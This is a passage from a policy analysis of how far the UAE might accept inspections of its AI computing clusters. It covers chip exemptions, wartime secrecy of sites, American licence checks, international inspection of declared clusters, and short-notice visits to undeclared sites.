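The exclusion would also be harder to limit with AI, because it might have to cover American companies' clusters abroad as well as the places and activities in the United States that it protects in the nuclear case. If the US military rented 5% of an American company's cluster near Abu Dhabi, Washington might declare the whole site off limits, because software can move the military work from one group of chips to another within minutes. Inspectors would then be unable to check the other 95%.

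One solution would be to let every country exempt a fixed number of chips, kept physically separate from the rest. Inspectors could count the exempt chips but not monitor what they were used for. If each chip could perform 10^15 operations a second and ran at 40 percent of that speed, 3,500 exempt chips could perform about 4 × 10^25 operations in a year. That is less than half of the 10^26 operations that some researchers have suggested as a threshold for closely scrutinizing a training run. The exemption would need to shrink as training methods improved, and the American armed forces would almost certainly ask for a much larger one.

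### Secrecy about sites in wartime

Iranian attacks have given the UAE a new reason to keep its computing sites secret, but the danger of declaring them varies by site. Just Security reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards have already released a video threatening the Stargate UAE campus, and that analysts can follow its construction from satellite images. Withholding the campus's location from inspectors would therefore not protect it, although details of its power supply and cooling could still help an attacker.

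Secrecy would matter more for the smaller, protected sites that the UAE is reportedly planning instead of a single campus. The UAE might agree to declare them in sealed form, for example by giving the inspectorate an encrypted list of locations and releasing the key to each entry only when inspectors were due to visit. The encryption would stop the government from quietly changing an entry later. But inspectors could not compare an entry with satellite images until they had its key, so the list would be less useful for finding undeclared sites.

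The UAE would also want to postpone visits during attacks, which is reasonable, since inspectors would be in danger too. But a delay would give anyone cheating time to move chips or delete files. Instruments that kept sending readings to a computer outside the country would reduce that risk. Emirati officials do not appear to have commented publicly on how they would reconcile inspection with wartime secrecy, so this account of their position is a guess.

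### American checks at American-supplied sites: likely

Of the possible requests, the UAE is most likely to accept inspections. G42 has already accepted licence inspections, and Al Otaiba has promised regular audits. The UAE would be most comfortable with checks on where the chips are and who uses them. It might also agree to report large training runs, since G42 told CSIS that it already pays particular attention to customers who train the most advanced models. A permanent right for American officials to monitor everything the chips compute would be a much larger request, with perhaps a 50% chance of being accepted. The Emirati armed forces would probably refuse such monitoring of their own chips.

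Predictability is the most useful thing the United States could offer in return. "We respect the U.S. system," one Emirati official told CSIS, "but as a partner we need stability." G42's chip approval lasts 270 days, compared with 30 years for the 123 agreement. A binding agreement could promise access to chips for ten years, for example, in exchange for a published right of inspection. The New Lines Institute's *U.S.-UAE AI Cooperation* suggests the more limited step of making chip trackers a formal part of bilateral rules. The April 2027 review of G42's approval would be a natural time to negotiate either. The same duties would have to apply to American companies in the UAE and to Saudi buyers, or G42 would again lose customers to competitors with lower costs.

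### International inspection of declared clusters: possible if others accept it

The UAE is unlikely to volunteer for AI inspections on its own, because it would bear a burden that its rivals would not, and the American companies on its territory could object. It would be more likely than not to consent if the United States and China had both joined an inspection agreement. The UAE depends on American chips and trades heavily with China, so it would have little to gain by staying outside an agreement that both supported, especially if membership were a condition of buying chips.

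The United States would help its case for inspections in the UAE by opening its own commercial clusters to inspectors first, as President Johnson offered to do with civilian nuclear plants in 1967.

Other host states would need to accept the same duties at the same time. The 2009 equal-terms clause gave the UAE only a right to ask for talks after a neighbour had obtained a better deal. An AI agreement could improve on this by taking effect in the UAE only once Saudi Arabia and other named hosts had ratified it, although any one of them could then delay the whole scheme.

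The UAE would more readily admit inspectors who counted chips and took power readings than inspectors who asked to see models or customers' data. It would also want the right to reject individual inspectors, as states can under the Additional Protocol. But if it rejected every Chinese inspector, as G42's present ban on Chinese staff would imply, it could not expect China to trust the findings.

### Short-notice visits to undeclared sites: unlikely

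On paper, the UAE has already agreed to something like this for nuclear inspectors. But the IAEA must start with environmental samples, and as far as anyone knows, the UAE had no secret nuclear programme for a sample to expose. AI inspectors could not rely on traces left by a training run, so they would have to get in quickly, while the machines were still running. They might need to enter a military or intelligence site, in a country that has recently been under attack.

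The UAE would be less unlikely to consent if inspectors could demand access only on narrow grounds. They might have to show, for instance, that a shipment of chips had never reached its declared destination, or that a building was giving off far more heat than its stated use could explain. They could begin by measuring the power supply from outside, where the IAEA would begin by taking samples. If the readings did not settle the question, the government could have a day or two to provide other evidence before it had to let inspectors in. The United States and every other host would have to accept the same procedure, and their exemptions for security work could be no larger than the UAE's.

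The UAE might also be more willing to accept inspections if it is asked early. Its Additional Protocol took effect years before the country had any reactor fuel, when giving inspectors nationwide access put almost nothing at risk. Most of its planned computing capacity is still unbuilt, so inspections would expose more later, as the government and its companies fill new sites with work they want to protect. But the war makes agreement difficult now, and there may be much more to hide by the time the war ends.
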